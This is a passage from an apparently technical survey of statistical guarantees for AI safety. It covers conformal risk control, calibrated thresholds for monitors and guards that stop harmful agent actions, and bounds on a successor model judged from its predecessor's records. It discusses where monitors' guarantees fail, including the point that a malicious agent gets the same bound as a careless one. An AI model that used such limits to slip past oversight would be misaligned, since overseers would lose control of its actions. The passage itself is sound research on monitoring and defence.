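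Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, addressed this by selecting outputs instead of listing them. Their method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected outputs that are in fact unacceptable. It trains a predictor of whether an output is acceptable, then compares each new output with the calibration outputs. The new output's p-value is

(1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs rated at least as highly) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

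A low p-value means that few unacceptable outputs received such a high rating. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard rule, then sorts the p-values of the m new outputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Gui and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, selecting from 500 new answers at a time and averaging the results over 500 repetitions. An answer counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. With a 5% limit on false discoveries, the method selected up to half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model that gave unacceptable answers about half the time. Accepting answers to which the models assigned at least a 95% probability of being correct exceeded the limit.

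In another test, on chest X-ray reports, a few hundred reference reports were enough for the method to make useful selections. A generated report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report, so a report that missed a tumor could pass if nearly all the other findings matched. The theorem limits how often selected outputs fail the developer's criterion, whether or not that criterion captures what matters.

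### From sets to behavior

Coverage is a yes-or-no matter, but some errors come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss with a known maximum B, such as the fraction of a tumor that an image model overlooks. A setting makes the system more or less cautious, and the developer picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

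Adding B accounts for the worst possible loss on the next example. The proof again considers the case where the next example is already known. A setting chosen using all n + 1 examples would have an average loss of at most α on them. By exchangeability, the next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under that setting is also at most α. The setting actually chosen is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is no higher.

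The last step requires that more caution never increase the loss on any example. Adjusting a threshold to enlarge the highlighted tumor region meets this condition, since highlighting more pixels never causes the model to overlook more of the tumor. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the overlooked fraction averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it applies only to the average.

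The condition can fail for agents, because a guard that stops an agent halfway through moving a customer's database may do more damage than no guard at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. This can happen because a bad setting may do well on the calibration tasks by luck. Suppose there are 5,000 settings, each of which fails on its own random half of all tasks. On ten calibration tasks, at least one setting will almost certainly have no failures. The rule will accept that setting at a target of 10%, even though it fails on half of all tasks.

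One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it is useful only if more caution rarely increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can increase as the setting becomes more cautious.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the condition altogether and instead runs a hypothesis test on each setting in a fixed list. The developer assumes that the setting's true risk is above α and computes how likely such good calibration results would then be. If they would be unlikely enough, the setting passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a risk of at most α, so the developer can choose the most useful one. The data must be i.i.d., and it may turn out that no setting passes.

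The threshold for passing has to account for the number of settings tested. Suppose the developer tests 20 settings on 3,000 tasks, with α = 1% and δ = 5%. Under the union bound, a setting passes with at most 15 failures. If the developer instead tests the settings in an order fixed before seeing the data, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass, a setting can pass with up to 20 failures. This procedure needs no correction for the number of settings because an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order does, and the chance of that is at most δ.

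### What a monitor's threshold can bound

Suppose a monitor (a second model) gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 1. Actions scoring at or below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. Conformal risk control can set this threshold to limit either of two rates, which are easy to confuse.

The executed-harm rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and go ahead. To keep it to 1% with 999 labelled actions, the developer raises the threshold as far as possible while letting through at most nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. If the sample contains only nine harmful actions, the rule lets everything through, and the bound still holds even though the monitor blocks nothing. With n labelled actions, a target below 1/(n + 1) makes the rule block every action, so a target of one in a million requires about a million labelled actions.

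To bound the miss rate, the probability that a harmful action gets through, the developer calibrates only on harmful actions. With 99 of them and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four. A new harmful action that is exchangeable with those 99 then has at most a 5% chance of getting through. If one action in a thousand is harmful, then on average at most one action in 20,000 is both harmful and missed, or at most 50 a day if the system takes a million actions a day.

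Harmful examples are hard to collect at that rate, because a sample of 3,000 actions would contain about three. The developer will probably have to stage them, and, as with planted failures, real ones may look different. A miss rate also doesn't show which of two models is safer. If the successor attempts harmful actions ten times as often as the predecessor and their monitors have the same miss rate, ten times as many harmful actions will get through.

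In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on monitors that check text as a model writes it. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose safety score falls below the threshold. They calibrated on whole outputs, so the guarantee covers a complete answer instead of a single step. They set thresholds for both the average guarantee and the PAC version.

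In one experiment, the monitor looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of these problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The miss rate stayed within the limit the researchers set for both models, but a strict limit produced many false alarms, especially for Claude. For harmful output, the researchers limited only false alarms and did not test a limit on misses.

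A monitor with a better score can meet the same guarantee with fewer false alarms. At a false alarm rate of about 30% on Mistral's solutions, a dedicated scoring model caught over 90% of the wrong ones, while a score based on Mistral's own word probabilities caught about half. Even a monitor with random scores can achieve a 5% miss rate by flagging 95% of all actions, including 95% of the harmless ones.

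### Guarding an agent

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and a calibrated threshold determines which actions run automatically. A second model reviews the blocked actions and recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user.

On 1,075 held-out examples with a 5% target, the threshold let 89.95% of actions run, and harmful actions that ran made up 2.42% of the total. In another experiment with the same threshold and the reviewing model in place, 93.30% of actions ran, and harmful actions that ran made up 5.67% of the total, above the target. This is probably because the reviewing model released some of the blocked actions. The calibration formula counts only actions that pass the threshold, so it doesn't cover harm from actions released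 later.

Feng and colleagues write that a setting of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. But their formula limits the harmful actions that run to 1% of all proposed actions, which is a weaker guarantee. If the guard lets only a fifth of proposed actions run, up to 5% of the actions that run can be harmful.

They also wrote a separate benchmark of 150 tasks that involve harm. With the guard, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of all steps. AutoGLM, a phone agent, had a lower rate, 3.58%, without a guard, but it carried out only 44% of steps, compared with 80% for the guarded system. The theorem doesn't apply to either figure, because the benchmark tasks come from a different source than the calibration data.

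A valid bound on single actions can still be weak for a long task. At an executed-harm rate of 1%, a run of 50 actions contains an average of 0.5 harmful actions. The actions in a run also depend on each other, which makes exchangeability hard to defend. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by calibrating on whole runs. It adds up the harm an agent causes before a guard stops it, and bounds the expected total for a new run. This total excludes any damage caused by the interruption itself, so stopping earlier can never increase it.

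Yu and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of two 14-billion-parameter models in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. They gave the risk scorer only the records that connect private data to outgoing actions, instead of the whole history. At intermediate risk limits, this roughly halved the input and let the agents finish more tasks on their own. A random selection of the same size did about as well, so the improvement seems to come from the shorter input rather than from how the records were chosen.

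### Groups and single inputs

No useful guarantee can hold at every input for every distribution, as the earlier example of a hidden task with a bizarre answer showed. A developer can still guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance.

Setting separate limits, as described earlier, for groups that don't overlap is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles. Dividing the data makes it more likely that some group's coverage will fall well below the target by chance. With 30 kinds of document and 99 calibration examples of each, every kind has 95% coverage on average, but there is a 54% chance that at least one has true coverage below 90%.

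*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) handles overlapping groups, such as legal documents and documents in French. The method fits a single formula that sets an example's threshold based on the groups it belongs to, rather than fitting a separate threshold for each group. The paper proves that, with high probability, the error in each group's coverage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of examples per group. Reducing this error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

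The groups can depend on the correct answer as well as the input. The guarantee on the monitor's miss rate is of this kind, since it applies to actions that are in fact harmful. The developer could also calibrate separately for harmful payments and harmful deletions, given enough examples of each. A type of harm that nobody anticipated would have no separate guarantee.

The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole and gives no probability for a single decision. When the agent lists Contracts and Invoices for a faded, handwritten document, we can't conclude that one of them is right with 95% probability, because the misses may be concentrated in documents like this one.

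The guarantee also doesn't depend on why a model behaves as it does. A careless agent and a malicious one with the same calibration scores and labels get the same threshold and bound. As with a judge's certificate, the developer has to establish the bound again for a successor model. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists as one of the method's assumptions that any trained model in the loss stays fixed.

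## Can a successor be judged from its predecessor's records?

The guarantees described so far depend on labelled runs of the successor itself. The developer may not want an untested model working on customers' files and accounts, but it already has records of millions of runs in which the predecessor did that work. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses those records to bound how well the successor would do, without running it.

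### Reweighting old runs

Each logged run, called an episode, is a sequence of situations s and actions a that ends with a score R between 0 and 1. For the office agent, R can be 1 for an acceptable run and 0 for an unacceptable one. To get an episode's importance weight, the developer divides the successor's probability of taking each recorded action by the predecessor's, then multiplies these ratios together:

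w = ∏ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The average of wR over all episodes estimates the successor's expected score.

The formula leaves out how websites, files and customers respond to the agent. Their responses affect an episode's probability, but the probability of each response to a given action is the same whichever model took it, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio. The developer needs the two models' probabilities for the recorded actions, but doesn't need to predict how the outside world responds.

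### A lower bound on the successor's score

A few episodes with huge weights can dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues show this on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With only 20 steps per episode, a weighted score could in principle reach about 2.5 billion, even though the true average must lie between 0 and 1. In 100,000 episodes, the largest weighted score was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

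Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest possible value. Here it gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a score that can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues instead replace every weighted score above a threshold c with c. This can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. If the n truncated scores have mean Ȳ and sample variance V, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

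expected score ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A low threshold cuts too much from the average, and a high one inflates the last term. The threshold can't depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the researchers chose it using a separate twentieth of the episodes. On the car problem, the best threshold was about 100 and the lower bound was 0.154.

Truncating the weights lowers the estimate, so it is safe only for finding a lower bound. If the developer weights failures and truncates the weights, the estimated failure rate comes out too low and the successor looks safer than it is. The developer therefore has to find a lower bound on the rate of acceptable runs and subtract it from one. That takes a lot of data, because nearly every run is acceptable and the variation in their weights raises V. If the weights have a variance of 1 and neither model ever fails, certifying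 a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence with this formula takes about 7.4 million labelled episodes, compared with 3,000 runs of the successor itself.

### Keeping the old model by default

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues turn the bound into a rule for replacing one policy with another. They use a fifth of the records to choose one candidate and the rest to compute a lower bound on its performance. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this bound reaches a chosen floor, such as the old policy's estimated score. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. This result doesn't show that the candidate is worse, because the records may be too few or too unlike the candidate's behavior.

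Their earlier tests on advertising show how much data the rule can need. In a simulator built from a large company's website data, the old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps and the new one about 0.086, or 12% more. With 2 million logged episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to justify the switch, and with 5 million it was 0.0803.

The same approach works for requirements other than a performance floor. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its generalization, Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and others introduced in 2019. The user sets a constraint, such as at most a 5% probability of causing harm, and a confidence level. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data give enough evidence that it meets the constraint. Later versions handle fairness constraints and some changes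 in the population.

### Long tasks

Small differences between the models multiply over a long task. Suppose the predecessor chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps, and the successor chooses one of them 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 whenever the recorded action is the one the successor prefers. An episode containing only such actions has a weight of 1.2^50, or about 9,100.

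That episode is extremely rare, and a typical weight is about 0.36. The average squared weight, which determines how much the estimate varies, is 1.04^50, or about 7. As a rule of thumb, 7 million records then give an effective sample size of about a million. If the successor instead chooses one action 90% of the time, the average squared weight is about 55 billion, and no realistic number of records is enough.

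*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives a bound that depends on this average instead of on the largest possible weight. For a score between 0 and 1, its penalty is

√(average squared weight × (1 − δ) / (δn))

With a million episodes and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.012 for the successor with the 60% preference. For the one with the 90% preference it is about 1,000, which makes the bound useless.

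Language models make the problem worse because every token is a choice. If the successor gives each token of a 5,000-token run a probability 1% higher than the predecessor does, the weight of that run is about 4 × 10^21.

### Actions the predecessor never took

Suppose the successor deletes old backups in 30% of tasks, and the predecessor never did. A deletion then has no defined weight, like a situation outside the test distribution's support. The calculation gives no error because it computes weights only for recorded actions, and none of them is a deletion.

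Language models usually give every token some probability, so the weight may be defined but useless. If the predecessor deletes backups once in a million tasks, 3,000 records have a 99.7% chance of containing no deletion, and any deletion that does appear has a weight of 300,000.

The average weight gives some warning. It should be close to 1, but here it will be about 0.7, because 30% of the successor's behavior is missing from the records. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound is still valid here, since it counts missing actions as if they scored zero. The successor's certified success rate can then hardly exceed 70%, so the developer keeps the predecessor. An estimate of the harm rate, however, can be too low, because it counts the missing actions as harmless.

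### Other estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a learned model's prediction of the score and uses the records to correct it. For a one-step task, each record contributes

V̂(s) + w(R − Q̂(s, a))

Here Q̂ is the predicted score of the recorded action, and V̂ is the average predicted score of the actions the successor might take. When the predictions are good, the large weights multiply only small errors. Even with bad predictions, the estimate is correct on average if the weights are exact and the records cover the successor's actions. Where the records don't cover those actions, the estimate depends entirely on the learned model's predictions.

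*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends this to tasks with many steps. Jiang and Li note that standard bounds apply, but that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use normal approximations instead. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill) develops the estimator further and often reduces its mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but this does not limit the error in a particular case.

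A self-normalized estimator divides the sum of wR by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and reduces its variation, but makes it biased. If one episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's score, whatever the true average is. A guarantee therefore has to bound the bias as well as the random error. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) does this, with a separate term for each, for a related estimator whose weights can't exceed a chosen limit.

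Other methods get tighter bounds by approximating how the average varies. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the records. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either method "semi-safe". They tested 95% bounds on skewed data, with 100,000 trials at each sample size. The truncated bound was never wrong, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the bootstrap can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. The paper combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment, and the resulting bounds are also approximate.

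*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) bounds a new policy's value without using importance weights. It considers all functions of a certain smoothness that could plausibly predict future scores given the data, and reports the highest and lowest values they allow for the new policy. The guarantee holds only if the true function is among those considered.

| Method | Is the stated confidence guaranteed? |
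|---|---|
| Truncated weighted average with the bound above | Yes, for a lower bound on the score |
| Doubly robust estimate with a strict bound | Yes, if the records cover the successor's actions and the largest weight is known |
| Doubly robust estimate with a normal approximation | No |
| Self-normalized estimate | Only if the bound includes the bias |
| t-test or bootstrap | No, though the error is often close to the target |
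| Value-function bounds | Yes, if the true function is in the assumed class |

The guaranteed methods that use importance weights also need independent episodes and correct probabilities for both models.

### Capping the successor

Conformal policy control changes the successor's behavior until the predecessor's records are enough to judge it. Prinster and colleagues limit how much likelier the successor can be than the predecessor to take any action. For a cap β, the new policy is

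π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β π_old(a | x))

where x is the context, meaning the request and everything else the model sees. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a customer asks the agent to free up disk space, and the cap is 2:

| Action | Predecessor | Successor | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 80% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
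| Compress them | 19% | 40% | 38% | 54% |
| Delete them | 1% | 30% | 2% | 3% |

The result is the predecessor if the cap is low enough and the successor if it is high enough. An action that the predecessor never takes has zero probability under any cap. This removes the problem of missing records, but it also rules out any new skill that depends on such an action.

The system can apply the cap by rejection sampling, without retraining either model. It draws an action from the successor, accepts it with probability min(1, β π_old / π_new), and draws again after a rejection. In the example, it always accepts archiving, but accepts compression 95% of the time and deletion one time in fifteen. Overall it accepts 70% of draws, so each action takes about 1.4 draws on average. When the cap is low, drawing from the predecessor and adjusting the acceptance rule can be more efficient.

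### Choosing the cap from the records

The developer could estimate the risk at many caps and pick the highest one that looks safe, but this favors caps whose risk the records happen to understate. Conformal policy control starts from the predecessor and raises the cap step by step, stopping when a cautious estimate of the risk first exceeds the target α. For a first successor, the condition is

(Σ w_i ℓ_i + w_max B) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α

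Here ℓ_i is the recorded loss, B is the largest possible loss, w_i is the capped policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the predecessor's, and w_max is the largest value this ratio can take. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the extra term allows for the worst possible result on the next case.

The condition severely limits how far the successor can differ from the predecessor. The weights average about 1, so with 3,000 clean records and a target of 0.1%, w_max can be at most about 3. If every task were like the disk-space example, the search would stop at a cap just under 2.2, and the agent would delete files in about 3% of tasks instead of the successor's 30%. If 3 of the 3,000 records were failures, even the predecessor's estimated risk would be 4/3,001, or 0.13%, which is above the target, so the predecessor would stay in place unchanged.

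If a 50-step run can be at most three times as likely under the successor as under its predecessor, the likelihood ratio can average only about 1.02 per step.

### The theorem and its stability term

Raising the cap doesn't always raise the risk, so the usual proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply. Prinster and colleagues first extend that method to losses that can rise or fall as a setting becomes more cautious. Their version, generalized conformal risk control, starts from the safest setting and stops before the average loss, including the worst-case allowance, first exceeds α. They prove that

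expected loss ≤ α + Kε

K is the most the loss can change per unit change in the setting, and ε limits how much the chosen setting changes on average when one calibration example replaces another. The extra term is necessary. The paper gives three loss functions for which the procedure's expected loss is 1.5 times the target, because the chosen setting always gives the held-out example its maximum loss.

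For conformal policy control, the corresponding result is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) ε

where ε now limits the average relative change in the cap. K disappears because the researchers prove that the capped policy changes smoothly. Raising the cap by 10%, for example, never raises any action's probability by more than 10%.

The theorem doesn't give a value for ε, and even a small one can matter a lot when the target is strict. Suppose the maximum loss is 1 and replacing one record changes the cap by 1% on average. A target of 1% then becomes a guarantee of about 2%, and a target of 0.1% becomes one of about 1.1%, eleven times the target. The theorem limits risk to the user's tolerance plus the stability term, although Prinster and colleagues describe the method as provably enforcing the tolerance itself.

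The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of records, so an unlucky set can produce a policy with a higher risk. A Seldonian algorithm gives a stricter guarantee, which holds with high probability for the policy it returns. But unlike the cap, it can't make another developer's existing model safer.

### Exact weights and practical ones

The theorem assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier records. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every possible order of the data, which is infeasible. The researchers' program instead treats all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies.

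A first successor avoids that approximation, since all its records come from one predecessor. But the program also estimates w_max from a sample of actions, and the sample may miss the action with the largest weight. When the possible actions are free-form text, the program must estimate the rescaling factor too. The theorem doesn't cover errors in these estimates, so the evidence that the program controls risk in practice comes from experiments.

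### Three experiments

One experiment, which did not involve capping a policy, tested generalized conformal risk control on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The system split each answer into claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, and this share can rise when the filter removes true claims. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the loss was at or below the target for each of 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and a version of conformal risk control that forces the loss to be monotonic. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on the accuracy of its labels.

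The other two tested conformal policy control itself. In one, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending. An artificial rule marked unusual records as risky and made them forbidden choices. The program started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and chose ten more. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than it did without the limit.

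The remaining experiment used a language model with 14 million weights to design sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Some pairs of neighboring tokens were forbidden. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training. The cap limited this share according to the chosen target, and targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

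These results show that the cap can restrain a policy that training has pushed toward bad actions. But a target of 20% is 200 times the developer's limit of 0.1%, and neither policy experiment involved an agent whose actions affect its later inputs.

### What the developer has to assume

The predecessor must already meet the target failure rate. Prinster and colleagues point out that any baseline will do if its risk is acceptable to the user, so a developer who knows little can set a loose target. Years of use help support a strict target only if someone has labelled the outcomes. A predecessor with a true failure rate of 0.3% can't support a target of 0.1%, even if its records happen to show a low enough rate.

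The developer must also compute both models' probabilities. It can compute them for the tokens its own models write, but many agents reason at length before they act. The probability of an action is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible to compute. The developer can instead use the joint probability of the recorded reasoning and action, but this adds thousands of ratios to the product. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio when exact probabilities are unavailable, and acknowledge that errors in the estimate void the guarantee.

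The two models' actions must also overlap. The cap ensures this by limiting the successor to actions the predecessor might take. If the successor's main advantage is a new way of doing the work, the cap may remove most of that advantage.

Finally, the contexts must keep coming from the same distribution. An office agent's own actions can break this condition, because each one affects what the agent sees next. The developer could treat a whole run as one action, but rejection sampling would then have to discard complete runs, and an agent can't take back an email it has already sent. Customers may also change the distribution by giving a more capable model harder tasks. Thomas and colleagues likewise assume that starting situations and the environment's responses stay the same, and warn that otherwise their guarantees are only approximate.

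If a payment service launches after the records end, both models still assign a probability to every action on its pages, so the developer can compute the ratios and apply the cap. But the records contain no outcomes of those actions for the developer to weight.

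## What survives when the shift is known or bounded?

A developer who knows how the distribution of incoming tasks has changed can correct for the shift and keep the guarantee. If the developer knows only a limit on the change, the guarantee has to cover the worst shift within that limit, and is often too weak to use.

### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift. The method counts each calibration score in proportion to the importance weight of its input, rather than counting all scores equally. It also includes the new input's weight in the total and treats that input's score as infinite, because the true score is not yet known. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the lowest score for which the scores at or below it carry at least 95% of the total weight.

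The proof adapts the rank argument, in which each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, an example's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the weighted ranks have the property that plain ranks have without the shift.

Suppose 90% of the calibration documents are typed and 10% are handwritten, while deployment will bring equal numbers of each. Typed documents get a weight of 0.56 and handwritten ones a weight of 5. With 100 calibration documents, the weights add up to 100, and a new handwritten document adds 5, or 4.8% of the new total. The calibration scores make up the other 95.2%, just enough to set a finite threshold that reaches 95%. With 80 calibration documents, the new one would make up 5.9% of the total, so no finite threshold would reach 95% and the agent would have to list all twelve folders.

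A shift is "known" here if the developer can compute the weight of every calibration input and every new input, up to a common factor that cancels, and knows that the right answer for a given input has not changed.

Without exact weights, the developer can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, p/(1 − p) estimates its weight. In the experiment on wing noise, this gave 91.0% coverage with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier, against a target of 90%. But each wing section had only five measurements, while requests to an office agent vary in far more ways. Logistic regression also assumed exactly the kind of shift the researchers had created. The random forest was sometimes certain that an input came from deployment, which implies an infinite weight,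 so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

Barber and Tibshirani rederive a theorem showing that wrong weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by up to half the weights' average absolute error. If handwritten documents turn out to be 60% of deployment instead of 50%, the correct weights are 0.44 and 6, and the guarantee drops from 95% to 85%.

### Allowing for uncertain weights

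*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) builds the uncertainty about the weights into the guarantee. The method first applies rejection sampling to the calibration data. If b is the largest possible weight, it keeps an example of weight w with probability w/b. The kept examples are i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson calculation applies to them. On average, m/b of the m examples remain. In the earlier example of routine and database tasks, where the largest weight was 5, the method would keep about 600 of the 3,000 tests.

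When the weights are estimates, the method uses an interval for each one and takes the worst case, giving each example its highest plausible weight if its prediction set misses the right answer and its lowest otherwise. The guarantee fails if the intervals are wrong or the calibration sample is unlucky, so the developer has to divide δ between these two possibilities.

To get the intervals, Park and colleagues sort calibration and deployment inputs into ten bins by a classifier's score and compare the counts in each bin. The method requires unlabelled deployment data and an assumption about how smoothly the two distributions vary within a bin. They set the smoothness parameter by hand and leave a rigorous way of estimating it to future work.

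They tested the method on image classifiers, with a target error of 10% and δ of 1 in 100,000. For the first two rows below, they calibrated on six image styles together and deployed on one. For the last row, they calibrated on ordinary photographs and deployed on artificially corrupted ones. Each entry gives the error rate and the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Deployment images | Possible labels | No correction | Weighted conformal, estimated weights | Weight intervals |
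|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 345 | 14.2%, 13 labels | 11.6%, 19 labels | 7.8%, 40 labels |
| Infographics | 345 | 36.3%, 36 labels | 11.4%, 165 labels | 7.8%, 216 labels |
| Corrupted photographs | 1,000 | 12.7%, 9 labels | 11.1%, 67 labels | 6.1%, 36 labels |

Only the intervals kept the error below 10% in all three cases. For infographics, this required listing more than half of all possible labels, because the underlying model was wrong about 71% of the infographics and reweighting cannot make a poor model informative.

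### Any distribution, if it is known

Importance weights for single inputs assume that examples are independent. Data that an agent collects are usually not, because earlier results influence what it does next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution of the data that has a probability density f. Given the n + 1 examples without their order, the probability that example i came last is

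(sum of f over all orderings that end with example i) / (sum of f over all orderings)

These probabilities replace the weights in the threshold calculation. With 99 calibration examples, there are about 10^158 orderings to sum over. The developer also has to know f, and someone who knew f completely could calculate the failure rate without a sample.

The formula becomes useful when most of f cancels. Under exchangeability, all of it cancels and each example gets the same probability. Prinster and colleagues also covered the case where an AI system chooses its next input based on past results, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. The unknown outcome probabilities then cancel, leaving only the system's choice probabilities, which its developer can compute. In simulated protein design and in tasks where a model picked its own training examples, the resulting method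 maintained its coverage where existing methods did not. The later work on capping a successor's behavior relies on the same idea.

### Measuring the size of a shift

A developer who can't describe the shift may still be willing to assume that it is small. There are several ways to measure its size:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. At a distance of 1%, no event can be more than 1 percentage point likelier in deployment than in the test.
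- A density ratio bound limits the importance weight itself. With a bound of 10, nothing is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test.
- Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the importance weights over test tasks. It allows some very large weights if they are rare enough.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average natural logarithm of the importance weight over deployment tasks. Logarithms grow slowly, so this measure tolerates large weights even more.
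- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It requires a distance between tasks, such as the number of words that differ.

The first four can apply to tasks and their outcomes together, and a bound then also covers conditional shift. If the developer bounds only the change in inputs, the guarantee also requires assuming that the successor's failure probability on a given input stays the same.

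If a successor has a tested failure rate of p, the worst shift adds as much probability to the tasks it fails as the bound allows. If the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions is at most d, the probability of failure can rise by at most d, so the new failure rate is at most p + d. If the density ratio of the new distribution to the old is at most B, each failing task can become at most B times as likely, so the new failure rate is at most Bp.

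For chi-squared divergence c, the increase in the failure rate equals the covariance between a task's weight and its result, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √c and √(p(1 − p)). For KL divergence k, the worst shift multiplies the probability of every failing task by the same factor, and the rate q is the solution above p of

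q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = k

A bound W on the Wasserstein distance limits the failure rate only if similar tasks have similar failure probabilities. Otherwise, a tiny change in wording could turn every success into a failure. If the failure probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, the failure rate is at most p + LW.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Worst-case rate | If the tested rate is 0.1% | Clean tests needed to keep the worst case at 0.1% |
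|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation d = 1% | p + d | 1.1% | No number is enough |
| Density ratio B = 10 | Bp | 1% | 30,000 |
| Chi-squared c = 1 | p + √(cp(1 − p)) | 3.3% | 3 million |
| KL k = 0.1 | q from the equation above | 3.7% | More than 10^47 |
| Wasserstein W = 0.1, with L = 10% | p + LW | 1.1% | No number is enough |

The last column uses the rule of three at 95% confidence. Under the total variation bound, even a successor that never fails in testing could fail on 1% of deployment tasks, and more testing can't lower that figure. The density ratio bound gives a much tighter guarantee when failures are rare, because it limits how many times more likely each failure can become in deployment. But a finite density ratio bound also assumes that deployment includes no situations outside the support of the test distribution.

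The actual failure rate can be far below these worst cases. In the example where database tasks rise from a tenth to half of all tasks, the failure rate measured before the shift was 0.3%. Ignoring sampling error, the exact weights give a rate of 1.06% after the shift, while the worst-case rate is 40.3% using the total variation distance (40%), 16% using the KL divergence (0.51), 7.6% using the chi-squared divergence (1.78) and 1.5% using the largest weight (5). A single number for the size of the shift leaves out which tasks became more common, and that determines whether the shift does any harm.

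### Robust prediction sets

The same formulas give prediction sets that hold for every shift within a limit. The developer uses them to convert the acceptable error rate into a stricter one, then calibrates at that rate. To keep errors at or below 5% after the shift, the developer has to calibrate at 4% under a total variation bound of 1%, 0.5% under a density ratio bound of 10, and 0.23% under a chi-squared bound of 1. The minimum number of calibration documents rises from 19 at a 5% rate to 24, 199 and 438 respectively. According to Park and colleagues, the sets that Cauchois and colleagues designed in 2020 are robust to all shifts with a bounded f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation, chi-squared and KL.

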